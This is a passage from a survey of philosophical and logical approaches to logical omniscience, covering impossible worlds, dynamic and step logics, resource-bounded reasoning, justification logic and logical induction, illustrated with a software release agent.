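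Jago's solution treats knowledge as vague. A party guest who takes three sweets isn't greedy and one who takes a thousand is, but nobody can say exactly how many sweets it takes to be greedy. Similarly, an agent's knowledge stops somewhere in a long derivation, but never determinately at any particular step.

Jago uses impossible worlds that can represent a sentence as true, false, both or neither. He ranks each world by the size of the smallest proof that it contradicts itself. A world that represents one sentence as both true and false has rank 1. A world that represents A and A → B as true and B as false has rank 3. Only worlds above some rank count as possibilities for a rational agent, and the cutoff is vague.

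Suppose the cut-off is high enough to exclude worlds of rank 3. An impossible world like w5 can still be open if it represents A and A → B as true and is silent about B, because its contents don't contradict each other. If it is open, the agent doesn't know B. But Jago also holds that it is vague which worlds are open to an agent. When no open world represents B as false, one admissible way of removing the vagueness is to exclude every impossible world that is silent about B, and the agent then knows B. Since the agent knows B on one way of removing the vagueness but not on another, it is indeterminate whether it knows B. Jago proves more generally that if an agent determinately knows some premises, it never determinately fails to know a trivial consequence of them.

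If Jago is right, nobody could properly assert that the release agent knows A and A → B but not B. This is plausible for a thoughtful person who has both premises in mind. It is harder to accept for a program that stores both sentences but has no code for combining them, since an engineer could read the code and see that it will never derive B. Jago could reply that such a program isn't rational, so his principle doesn't apply to it. That reply is fair, but it means we can't use his theory to understand how such programs behave.

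### Topic, fragments and lost knowledge

Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, try instead to say which trivial consequences an agent can miss. They treat a sentence's content as the worlds where it is true together with its topic, or what it is about. One content includes another if it guarantees the other's truth and its topic covers the other's topic. Anyone who knows that Jones is horrendously late knows, without inferring it, that he is late, because the second claim is part of the first. But someone can know that France will go to war without knowing that France will either go to war or develop nuclear weapons, because the second claim adds the topic of nuclear weapons.

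Topic doesn't explain the release agent's failure, since A → B is already about whether the release is safe. For cases like this, Hawke and colleagues rely on fragmentation. In their example, Jones knows that Mary is a New Yorker, that Fred is a Bostonian, and that Boston is north of New York, but hasn't realised that Mary would travel north to visit Fred. As with Stalnaker's fragments, the release agent can know A in one "frame of mind" and A → B in another without knowing B in either, although distribution still holds within a single frame.

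An agent that combines two frames of mind doesn't always come to know the conclusion, because it can lose knowledge by learning more, as the car owner would if Doug reported that the car had been towed away. Someone may know in one frame that her tax return contains no mistake, and in another that if it contains no mistake, her reliable accountant was wrong to report one. When she combines the two, she should start to doubt the return. Hawke and colleagues therefore reject even the principle that an agent who knows A and A → B in separate frames will know B once it combines them.

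They acknowledge that their logic still attributes too much knowledge in some cases. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved it. It has the same topic as "Goldbach's conjecture is either true or false", and if it is true, both sentences are true in all worlds. In that case, their logic implies that anyone who knows the second sentence also knows the conjecture. They suggest that admitting mathematically impossible worlds may fix this.

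Like Bjerring and Tang, Jago objects that an agent can have all its premises in a single frame of mind and still miss most of what follows. A release agent that has just read A and A → B in the same file but doesn't infer B may be an example. Hawke and colleagues can answer that they are describing what is part of a piece of knowledge, and they explicitly set aside what an agent can compute. This protects their theory but doesn't explain why the agent misses the inference.

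Part of the disagreement is about what counts as knowing. Hawke and Özgün, in *Truthmaker Semantics for Epistemic Logic*, distinguish three things a logic of knowledge might describe: what people ordinarily count as knowing, what an agent with unlimited computing power could know from the same evidence, and what an agent's knowledge gives it enough justification to believe. Someone who knows the axioms of set theory has enough justification to believe a theorem they have never heard of, and could know it with unlimited computing power, but they don't know it in the ordinary sense. Similarly, the release agent can have excellent justification for B before it concludes B.

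A list or an awareness set that leaves out B doesn't show whether the agent is one detachment or a million steps away from concluding B. *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance* therefore proposes letting agents keep all their rules of inference but limiting how many times they can apply them.

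## How can reasoning be modelled as steps that take time?

In a model that includes time, an agent can know some premises now and their conclusion later. For example, a release agent may know that the release is safe if the tests pass, and that the tests passed, but still be one application of modus ponens away from knowing that the release is safe. Static models can describe what the agent knows before or after this inference, but not the inference itself.

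Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, argues that this omission prevents static models from meeting two demands at once:

1. The knowledge of an agent with limited resources is not closed under any non-trivial rule of logic.
2. If such an agent knows a valid inference's premises and the rule it uses, the agent can infer the conclusion, given enough resources.

For example, someone who knows A and knows B may not know a sentence that joins a hundred copies of them with "and" in a complicated order. If every world in the model, possible or impossible, must obey the rule for "and", she knows that sentence automatically, which violates the first demand. If impossible worlds can ignore the rule, the model does not imply that she could infer even "A and B", which violates the second.

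### Knowledge after some thought

The ordinary distribution axiom, K(A → B) → (KA → KB), puts the premises and the conclusion at the same moment. Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, replaced it in 1997 with a weaker axiom:

K(A → B) → (KA → ⟨F⟩KB)

Here ⟨F⟩X means that X is true after some sequence of one or more reasoning steps by the agent. So an agent who knows a conditional and its antecedent can come to know the consequent by reasoning, but may never do so because it may think about something else.

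Under other axioms, the agent can come to know each axiom of propositional logic. It can therefore come to know every tautology, by the same induction that earlier led from small steps to omniscience. If A is a tautology, ⟨F⟩KA is a theorem of Duc's logic, but KA is not. At a given moment the agent may know no logical truths at all, and it may know "A and B" without knowing A.

The agent also has to remember its premises while it thinks, so Duc assumes that what it knows stays known. He has to exclude sentences about ignorance, because an agent may notice that it doesn't know whether the release is safe and then work out that it is, at which point the earlier observation is no longer true. For the same reason, Duc rejects the principle that an agent that doesn't know A can always discover its ignorance by introspection. He adds that a version with dates would be reasonable, since an agent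 can know at noon that it didn't know A a minute earlier.

Duc's axioms also cover longer inferences. Let p be "the tests pass", q "the program gives the right output for every input" and r "the release is safe". Suppose the agent knows p, p → q and q → r.

1. By the revised axiom, ⟨F⟩Kq.
2. After that course of thought, the agent knows q and still knows q → r. The axiom applies again, so ⟨F⟩⟨F⟩Kr.
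3. Two courses of thought in a row make one longer course of thought, so ⟨F⟩Kr.

Duc's logic separates what the agent knows now from what it could work out, but it doesn't distinguish easy conclusions from hard ones. It represents a conclusion the same way whether reaching it takes one application of modus ponens or a million.

In his 2001 thesis, Duc tried to count the steps. K⁰A means the agent already knows A, and KⁿA means n steps of reasoning are enough for it to learn A. Another operator means some number of steps is enough, which is the implicit knowledge of the standard logic. If the agent starts with the three premises, one would expect K¹q and K²r to hold. Artemov and Kuznets credit Duc with bringing complexity theory into the problem, but they describe the project as unfinished. He expressed the resources needed for reasoning through functions he left unspecified. As far as they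 knew, nobody had found convenient models for the logic or shown that a program could decide which sentences are its theorems.

### Step logic

Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis had already developed a logic that tracks an agent's reasoning over time in the 1980s. In this step logic, later renamed active logic, the agent has a list of beliefs at each time step and applies rules of inference to that list to get the next one. If the list at step 0 contains p, p → q and q → r, the agent adds q at step 1 and r at step 2.

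The agent also has a belief about which step it is on and updates it as it reasons, so it can notice that a deadline has passed while it was thinking. An agent in a Kripke model can't do this because its reasoning takes no time. Step logic can also handle contradictions. If the list contains both A and its denial, the agent can record the conflict and stop carrying either sentence forward, instead of inferring every sentence from the contradiction.

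At each step, this agent draws every conclusion that one application of its rules allows. We can therefore predict exactly when it will reach r, but only because it never has to choose between inferences.

### Naming the rules

Rasmussen records which rules an agent uses, in what order, and how much time each one takes. In his logic, ⟨R⟩ᶜX means that X is true after some application of rule R at cost c, where c is a whole number of time units. If MP stands for detachment and each detachment costs 1, the release agent's situation is:

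⟨MP⟩¹⟨MP⟩¹Kr

The operators show that deriving r takes two detachments and two units of time. Some derivations need several rules in a fixed order. For instance, if an agent knows "not not A" and A → B, it has to remove the double negation before it can detach B.

Rasmussen's logic can also describe an agent that has some rules and lacks others, whereas Duc's agents all have the same complete set of axioms, so they can eventually derive every tautology.

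One of Rasmussen's axioms is too strong as he states it. Under this axiom, after a suitable detachment, the agent knows the conclusion and everything else that was true before is still true. But "the agent doesn't know B" may have been true before, in which case the axiom implies that the agent now both knows B and doesn't. To avoid this contradiction, a model would have to exclude agents that know A and A → B without knowing B, which would restore the distribution axiom. Duc's restriction on which sentences persist would solve the problem.

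Rasmussen left building models for later. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, built two kinds of model, one of which uses impossible worlds. Rasmussen, who later published as Mattias Skipper, developed an impossible-worlds model of belief with Jens Christian Bjerring in 2018. Their model counts applications of inference rules without naming the rules, and ⟨n⟩ stands for a chain of n applications. The worlds an agent considers possible change as it reasons, so the agent can come to believe the consequences within n steps.

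### A budget for one step

Counting steps doesn't settle how many steps an agent can manage. In her dissertation, *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, Solaki (2021) objects that Bjerring and Skipper give no independent reason to think that n steps are feasible and n + 1 are too many. In her model, each inference uses a specified amount of the agent's limited resources, and the agent can apply a rule only if it has that rule and enough resources left.

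The release agent again has p, p → q and q → r, and we assume each detachment takes one unit. Three worlds are open to the agent. In w, the actual world, p, q and r are all true. The other two, u and v, are impossible worlds. In Solaki's model, the list of sentences for such a world can't include both a sentence and its denial.

| Moment | World u | World v | What the agent has learned | Total cost |
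|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | p, p → q, q → r | p, p → q, q → r, not r | | 0 |
| After detaching q | adds q | adds q | q | 1 |
| After detaching r | adds r | ruled out | q and r | 2 |

At the start, the agent doesn't know q, because q is missing from u and v. The first detachment replaces each of these worlds with one that also contains q. The agent now knows q, but not r, which is missing from u and false in v. The second detachment adds r to u. It can't add r to v, which contains "not r", so the agent discovers that v was inconsistent and stops considering it possible.

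With a budget of 2, the agent comes to know that the release is safe. With a budget of 1, it stops after the first detachment. It then knows that the program gives the right output for every input, and that the release is safe if the program does this, but it has no budget left to combine the two.

The order of the steps matters too. If the agent tries to detach r first, it fails because it doesn't yet have q. In Solaki's model the failed attempt still uses up a unit, so an agent with a budget of 1 has none left to detach q. An agent with a budget of 2 could then detach q, but not r.

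An agent that has stored p → r, "if the tests pass, the release is safe", needs only one step, detachment, to conclude r from p. Someone else may have derived that conditional, or the agent may have derived it earlier, when it had more time. Saving steps is a good reason to store conditionals, but the agent then no longer sees the premises they rest on.

Solaki lets the budget cover several resources. In her example, Alice sees two cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and knows that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The first card shows the letter A and the second shows the number 7. Alice can infer by detachment that the first card has an even number on its back. She can also infer that the second has no vowel, using modus tollens, the step from A → B and "not B" to "not A".

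Detachment takes 1 unit of time and uses 2 of memory, while modus tollens takes 3 units of time and uses 2 of memory. Alice starts with 5 units of time and 4 of memory, so she can do both and have 1 unit of time and no memory left. With 3 units of time instead of 5, she could do either inference but not both.

The numbers are illustrative, though psychologists have found that modus tollens is harder for people than detachment. Solaki notes that psychologists disagree about why, and therefore about how to measure an inference's difficulty. An engineer can directly measure the resources a program uses for each inference, but for a person, a budget that runs out after exactly 17 steps is more precise than the evidence supports. Jago would say that nobody can identify the exact step at which a person's knowledge stops.

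An agent can also spend a budget on information. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) describes perfect reasoners who pay a reliable source to answer questions. In its example, three countries want to learn a fact about the universe by building a telescope. They have 15, 10 and 5 units of money, and building it in their own country would cost 30, 20 and 30 respectively. None can afford it alone, but the first two can pay 10 each and build it in the second country.

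In this model, asking about a tautology never uses resources, and logically equivalent questions always use the same amount. A release agent would need resources to run its tests, but none to work out every logical consequence of the results. Real agents need resources for both, so the model complements Solaki's, in which reasoning uses resources.

### Bounds on depth

Another approach limits how complicated an agent's reasoning can get while leaving its length unlimited. Marcello D'Agostino and colleagues have developed a series of propositional logics of this kind, which they call depth-bounded.

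At depth 0, an agent applies simple rules to the information it already has. For example, it can infer B from "A or B" and "not A". At greater depths, it can also reason by cases, which means supposing that a sentence is true, then supposing that the same sentence is false, and accepting whatever follows both times. The depth is the largest number of these suppositions the agent may nest.

Suppose the agent knows that a fault is in either the parser or the network code, and that the release is unsafe in either case. Concluding that the release is unsafe requires depth 1, because the agent has to consider two cases. If the fault is in the parser, the release is unsafe. If it isn't, the fault is in the network code, and the release is still unsafe. Even "the tests pass or they don't" requires depth 1, because the depth 0 rules yield nothing without premises.

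For any fixed depth, a program can decide in polynomial time what follows from a set of premises, although the polynomial grows with the depth. Every valid propositional inference can be drawn at some depth. But no single depth covers them all unless P = NP, meaning that a computer can quickly find any solution it can quickly check. A depth that covered them all would let a program decide validity in polynomial time.

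A depth bound doesn't limit the number of steps in an inference. The inference from p, p → q and q → r to r has depth 0, and so does a chain of a million detachments. An agent that knows everything available at depth 0 therefore knows r as soon as it knows the premises. This is a reasonable idealisation of a fast computer with short chains to follow, but it can't describe an agent that infers q but stops before inferring r.

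*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) uses "depth" differently, to mean how many layers of "knows that" an agent can handle. "The release is safe" has depth 0, "Bob knows that the release is safe" has depth 1, and "Ann knows that Bob knows that the release is safe" has depth 2. An agent can know a sentence only if the agent's depth is at least the sentence's depth.

Arthaud and Rinard's main application is the muddy children puzzle. Several children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead but their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks who knows whether they are muddy. If k children are muddy, those who reason perfectly work out that they are muddy when he asks for the kth time. Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child can solve the puzzle only if it has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that it does.

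Their logic keeps the distribution axiom and, for theorems within the agent's depth, necessitation. So even an agent of depth 0, which can't think about what Bob knows, knows every propositional tautology.

### Does "can come to know" restore omniscience?

Artemov and Kuznets argue that Duc's logic avoids omniscience for the operator K but brings it back for ⟨F⟩K. K describes an agent that isn't omniscient, but only because it need not reason. ⟨F⟩K describes an agent that does reason, and the standard principles for K nearly hold for ⟨F⟩K. In particular, whenever A is a tautology, the agent can come to know A. ⟨F⟩K doesn't distinguish tautologies the agent could recognise at a glance from those that would require a computation nobody could finish.

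They therefore propose a test that measures how much work a claim of knowledge leaves out. For each assertion such as KF that the system can prove, the test compares the size of the smallest proof of F with the size of the assertion.

- A system passes the weak test if F always has a proof whose size is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of the assertion.
- It passes the strong test if an algorithm can construct a proof of F from the assertion in polynomial time.

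They compare the proof with the assertion because a system can record the agent's work in the assertion. An assertion that includes enough information about how the agent reached F will be long when the proof is long.

In ordinary modal logic, the formula KF means that the agent knows F, but it doesn't include the reasoning that led the agent to F. KF is only one symbol longer than F, and the agent knows every theorem. If the logic passed the weak test, every theorem F would therefore have a proof of a size polynomial in the length of F. A computer could check such a proof quickly, so deciding which sentences are theorems would be in NP. But this problem is at least as hard as deciding which sentences are tautologies, which is co-NP-complete. NP would then equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the logic passed the strong test, an algorithm could also find the proofs quickly,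 which would imply the even less likely P = NP.

This argument applies to any proof system for the logic, provided a computer can check its proofs quickly, so a better set of rules wouldn't help. Nor would weakening necessitation so that the agent automatically knows only the axioms and has to derive everything else. In the logic that Artemov and Kuznets examine, this change keeps the same theorems but makes their proofs longer, so each KF leaves even more work unstated.

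Duc's ⟨F⟩KF fails for a similar reason. It is only slightly longer than F, because it indicates that the agent has to make some effort but not how much. Artemov and Kuznets show that it can't pass the weak test either unless NP = co-NP, even when they measure a proof by its number of lines.

### Keeping a record of the proof

The simplest remedy is to record the number of steps. Artemov and Kuznets attach a number n to the claim that an agent knows F, and count the resulting formula as n symbols longer than F. The agent learns an axiom in one step. If it can learn A → B in n steps and A in m, it can learn B in n + m + 1, where the extra step is inferring B from A and A → B. For example, if it can learn each of p, p → q and q → r in one step, it can learn q in three and r in five.

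This system passes the weak test if we measure a proof's size in lines, because a claim with the number n never needs more than about 3n lines. It passes only because n counts as n symbols. In decimal notation, 1,000,000 has only seven digits, so a seven-digit label would again stand for a million steps.

Recording how the steps fit together works better. The label for r then shows that the agent used one premise and the result of an earlier detachment. It doesn't show which axioms the agent started from, so anyone reconstructing the proof has to guess them. But with the right guesses, the proof is short even when measured by the number of symbols, and the system passes the weak test in this stricter sense.

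Justification logic, which Artemov developed from his earlier logic of proofs, also records the axioms. It replaces "the agent knows F" with "t is a justification for F", which logicians write as t:F. The distribution axiom becomes:

s:(A → B) → (t:A → (s · t):B)

If s justifies a conditional and t justifies its antecedent, the combination s · t justifies the consequent. Suppose x is the agent's justification for p, y for p → q and z for q → r. Then y · x justifies q, and z · (y · x) justifies r. The second expression shows that the agent made two detachments and which premises it used in each. After a chain of a million detachments, the expression would have about two million symbols.

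| Claim of knowledge | What it records about the reasoning | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| KF in ordinary modal logic | Nothing | Fails the weak test unless NP = co-NP, and the strong test unless P = NP |
| Duc's ⟨F⟩KF | That some reasoning takes place | Fails the weak test unless NP = co-NP |
| F with a number of steps | How many steps | Passes the weak test if proof size is the number of lines |
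| F with a diagram of steps | How the steps fit together | Passes the weak test if proof size is the number of symbols |
| t:F in justification logic | How the steps fit together, and which axioms they use | Passes the strong test |

The failures depend on unproved assumptions about complexity, but the passes don't. For justification logic, Artemov and Kuznets describe the algorithm. It reads the axioms and the order of the steps from the justification, then fills in the formulas one by one. (The version they test is a simple one, with a different label for each type of axiom.)

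The strong test is still easier to pass than it may sound, because the algorithm starts with a justification. Finding one for a given F may be as infeasible as factoring a large number. Justification logic therefore leaves reasoning as hard as it was, and only requires us to write down something about as long as the reasoning whenever we say that an agent knows F.

Artemov and Kuznets's test covers only claims to know theorems. "The release is safe" isn't a theorem, and the agent derives it from premises that happen to be true. Artemov and Kuznets leave extending the test to such cases for future work. The notation z · (y · x) still applies to the release agent, and an engineer who discovers that y was a mistake can use it to find every conclusion that depended on y.

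### Which inference will the agent draw?

Most of these models describe what an agent could infer, without predicting what it will infer. In Duc's logic, ⟨F⟩KB means that some course of thought leads the agent to know B, but the agent may take another. Artemov and Kuznets point out that this is also true of knowledge in n steps, since an agent that follows a bad strategy or does nothing may know no more after n steps than before. For their own test, they assume an agent that wants the knowledge it lacks, has all the relevant information and is limited only by its resources.

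Rasmussen's example of Mary shows how easily an agent could infer something else. Mary is about to leave the house, sees that it is raining, and knows that if it is raining she should wear a rain jacket. With one detachment, she could conclude that she should wear the jacket. But she knows many other conditionals, and could use one of those to infer something about her bus or her lunch instead. Rasmussen's logic can express that some detachment leads her to the jacket and that not every detachment does, but it can't express which one she will make.

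Step logic predicts what the agent will infer, because the agent infers everything it can at each step, which soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent starts with three sentences, and its only rule is to use "and" to join any two sentences it has, in either order, or a sentence and itself. It has 12 sentences after one step, 147 after two, 21,612 after three and more than 467 million after four, but the added sentences contain no new information.

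An agent that chooses its inferences avoids this growth but has to search. If 100 inferences are available at each step, there are 10 billion possible sequences of five. Five steps are enough if the agent happens to pick the right sequence, but it may need far more to find that sequence by trial and error. Choosing well also takes time, which a model omits if it counts only the time spent applying rules.

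These models therefore predict what an agent can't know more reliably than what it will know. If the fastest derivation of r takes 2 units of time and the agent has only 1, it will not derive r, whatever strategy it follows. With 2 units, it may still fail, because the release agent might use the first to derive "the tests pass or it is Tuesday" and have only enough time left to reach q.

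## How confident should a reasoner be in what it has not yet proved?

A reasoner may have to act before it has time to prove a conclusion, so it needs to know how confident to be in that conclusion. Suppose an agent is handling a software release that depends on a function never returning a negative number. The agent has the function's full source code, but the release is due today and testing every permitted input would take a month. After a thousand random trials without a negative result, the agent is 95% confident that no input gives one. This confidence seems sensible, but it is inconsistent with standard probability theory.

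The theory works well for uncertainty about things like coin tosses. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with uncertainty about what a computer will output. Someone may know exactly what a program does, for example that it checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not have had time to do the calculation. They need more thought rather than more observations. The release agent is in the same position, because the code already determines what the function can return.

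### Why the axioms require certainty

When probabilities attach to sentences, they obey three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives in this form:

1. P(A) is never negative.
2. If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B are logically incompatible, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Probabilism is the view that a rational person's credences obey these axioms. The second axiom is half of logical omniscience, stated for certainty instead of knowledge. The other half is that nobody may be more confident of a claim than of anything that follows from it. To prove this, suppose that A entails B.

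1. "B or not B" is a logical truth, so P(B) + P(not B) = 1. The same holds for any sentence, so no probability exceeds 1.
2. A and "not B" are incompatible, so P(A or not B) = P(A) + P(not B), and this sum is at most 1.
3. Since P(not B) = 1 − P(B), it follows that P(A) ≤ P(B).

If a function never returns a negative number, the theory of personal probability requires an agent that is certain of the function's code and the programming language's rules to be certain of that too. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage complained that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. His complaint appears in Ian Hacking's paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, also from 1967.

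Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the axioms by treating credences as prices. Someone with credence 0.9 in a sentence will accept any price over 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. If the sentence is a logical truth, a bookmaker can buy the ticket for 95 cents and collect a dollar whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if it is bound to lose money.

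A similar trick works against anyone who is more confident of A than of B when A entails B. Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. It will buy a ticket that pays $1 if A is true for 79 cents, and sell a ticket that pays $1 if B is true for 61 cents. It can't recover the 18-cent difference, because whenever it collects on A it must also pay out on B.

| A | B | Agent collects on A | Agent pays out on B | Agent's overall result |
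|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 100 cents | 100 cents | loses 18 cents |
| false | true | 0 | 100 cents | loses 118 cents |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | loses 18 cents |
| true | false | 100 cents | 0 | gains 82 cents |

The agent gains only in the last row, which is impossible because A entails B. But as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker needs only to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. A bookmaker who already knows the result of a horse race can also take a bettor's money, and nobody concludes from this that being unsure about the race is irrational. The two cases differ in the argument because a loss counts as certain when it occurs in every logically possible world, whether or not the agent can tell which worlds are possible.

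A more recent argument uses accuracy instead of money. Credence 0.9 in a logical truth is off by 0.1 in every possible world, while credence 1 is never off. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, replies that being accurate isn't the same as being rational. Someone who was certain of Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing of any proof would be accurate but not rational.

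### Boolean tautologies and the rest of mathematics

The requirement is weaker if "logical truth" covers only Boolean tautologies, the sentences that are true in every row of a truth table. The forum post *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* defends this reading. It describes a language whose simple sentences are about points in space and time, such as "this point is blue", and a table that gives a probability to every combination of their truth values. Since the probabilities add up to 1 and "blue or not blue" is true in every row, that sentence gets probability 1. Fermat's Last Theorem isn't a combination of such sentences, so it gets no probability, and a poker player can use probability theory without having a view about the theorem.

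A commenter replied with an example from Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s. In this theory, each hypothesis is a computer program that might have produced the data, and shorter programs start with higher probabilities. One program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and prints the observed data only if it finds one. A reasoner can't tell whether this hypothesis fits the data without knowing whether the theorem is true.

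The post's author found this convincing but still doubted that the reasoner had to give the theorem itself a probability. Both views may be right, because the table need not include the theorem, but nobody could fill in the table correctly without knowing whether the theorem is true. A release agent has the same problem with the hypothesis "this function caused the crash", because it has to know what the function does before it can tell how well the hypothesis fits.

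Boolean omniscience is also a demanding requirement, since probably no fast method recognises every tautology. Even short ones take some work to check. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a student who has just learned truth tables and has to test Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. She isn't irrational if she is unsure of it at first and grows more confident as each of the four rows comes out true.

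### Worlds a person has not ruled out

Hacking kept the betting argument but changed the set of worlds used to judge the bets. In Pettigrew's version of the proposal, a set of bets counts against someone only if it loses in every world that is "personally possible" for them, meaning one they haven't ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Some of these worlds may be logically impossible. If the agent in the betting example hasn't worked out that A entails B, it hasn't ruled out the last row of the table. As far as it can tell, the bets might make money, so its credences are permissible.

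Pettigrew shows how the requirements become stricter as a person reasons. Let C be a complicated sentence that is in fact equivalent to "A or B".

| What the person has worked out | Open worlds | What their credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how A, B and C are related | 8 | Each lies between 0 and 1 |
| C is equivalent to "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), but at most P(A) + P(B) |
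| Also, A and B can't both be true | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

The same approach shows how to revise credences after a piece of reasoning. Suppose someone who knows that C is equivalent to "A or B" has credence 3/12 in A, 8/12 in B and 9/12 in C. These credences fix the weights of the four open worlds: 2/12 for both A and B, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If the person then works out by reasoning alone that A and B can't both be true, they update just as they would after an observation, by dropping the world with weight 2/12 and rescaling the others to add up to 1. Their credence in A falls to 0.1, in B to 0.6 and in C to 0.7.

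Dogramaci worries that theories of this kind end up requiring nothing. He is criticizing a related proposal by Robbie Williams, in which the relevant worlds are those the person thinks might be actual. A student who has followed a proof and accepts all its premises can still insist that the conclusion might be false, and the theory would permit this doubt. Pettigrew replies that even if, for each sentence, somebody may doubt it, it doesn't follow that any one person may doubt them all. For example, he has derived (p → q) → (not q → not p) many times when teaching logic, so he has ruled out all the worlds where it is false. If a mental slip left him only 50% confident of it, he would be irrational.

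This reply assumes that ruling out a world is different from ceasing to take it seriously. Pettigrew leaves open exactly how reasoning rules worlds out. The difference is easier to see in a program, because an engineer can check whether the program has stored a proof and, separately, what probability it assigns to the conclusion.

### Learning that A entails B

In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed treating "A entails B" as a sentence with its own probability, in response to a problem Clark Glymour had raised about old evidence. Astronomers had long known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, and physicists counted the explanation strongly in the theory's favour. But if someone is already certain of the evidence E, the probability of a hypothesis H given E is just the probability of H, so E can't support H. Garber answered that physicists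 had learned something new, that H entails E.

Write A⊢B for the sentence "A entails B". Garber's constraint, in which the commas mean "and", is:

P(A, B, A⊢B) = P(A, A⊢B)

The two sides are equal exactly when A and A⊢B have zero probability of being true while B is false. The equality is detachment for credences, since anyone who becomes certain of A and of A⊢B must also be certain of B.

To see how learning an entailment can support a hypothesis, suppose a physicist is certain of E and has these credences:

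| | H⊢E is true | H⊢E is false |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

At first H has probability 0.3. When the physicist learns that H entails E, only the first column remains, and the probability of H rises to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. Pettigrew points out that learning the material conditional H → E couldn't raise the probability of H, because the physicist is already certain of E and therefore of H → E.

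Garber's constraint permits this increase but doesn't guarantee it. If the first column had been 0.1 and 0.3, and the second 0.2 and 0.4, H would still have started at 0.3 but would have fallen to 0.25. The constraint also doesn't determine how confident someone should be that A entails B before they find a proof.

Haim Gaifman's 2004 theory limits a reasoner's resources more directly. As Pettigrew describes it, a person does all their logical reasoning at a given time within a restricted language, and calculations that need anything outside that language don't constrain the person's credences. Someone who can't yet compute the 87,653rd digit of π could then have credence 0.1 that it is a 7. This seems right, because each digit seems to turn up about a tenth of the time. But merely exempting people from calculations they haven't done would also permit a credence of 0.9.

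### Prices for unproved sentences

Logical induction is an attempt to say which credences are reasonable before a proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues, who were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also start from the betting argument. Whereas Hacking added worlds, they restrict the bookmaker, so that a Dutch book counts against a reasoner only if an efficient program could construct it. The definition has several parts:

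1. A theorem prover works through the proofs of some theory, such as arithmetic. By day n it has a finite list of theorems.
2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the reasoner's credence.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a program that can react to all the prices so far, but the time it takes to choose its strategy for day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.
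4. The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true. On day n, the definition considers every assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems on the list true.
5. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount.
6. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

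For example, given a sentence and its double negation, one trader buys shares in the cheaper one and sells shares in the more expensive one. The two shares are always worth the same, so the trader keeps the difference in price. If a gap of at least 5 cents kept reappearing, the trader's winnings would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices for the two sentences must therefore converge.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. Because each trader's orders have to vary continuously with the prices, a trader that buys a share at a low price and sells it at a high one must do neither at some price in between. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, guarantees prices at which the trader can't make a profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

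The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one, giving each a budget and later ones less weight. It then sets prices so that the combined trader can gain at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, which is less than a dollar in total. No single trader can exploit these prices, because if one could, the combined trader could too.

### What a logical inductor learns

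*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, sketches how the main results follow. The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60, making 20 cents each time. A similar argument shows that the limiting prices obey the probability axioms. A logical inductor is therefore logically omniscient about its theory, but only after infinitely many days.

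A much simpler program could also become certain of every theorem eventually, by pricing each sentence at zero until the theorem prover reached it. The more impressive result concerns sentences it hasn't reached. Suppose an efficient program produces one theorem a day, and the nth theorem takes far longer than n days to prove. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches a dollar as n grows. If it stayed below 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could keep profiting by buying these shares and waiting for the proofs.

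Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor's confidence in unproved claims to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan produced theorems, often without rigorous proofs, and Hardy tried to verify them. After enough had checked out, Hardy would have had good reason to trust the next one before proving it. Similarly, suppose a code generator writes one function a day, and each can be proved never to return a negative number. A logical inductor would eventually be almost certain of this for each new function on the day it appeared, without trying every input.

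A logical inductor also learns patterns in sentences whose truth looks random. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, its credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10%. It can handle a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor's credence in it on a given day is below 50%. Any credence clearly above or below 50% on that day would be a mistake, and over a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, the credence approaches 50%.

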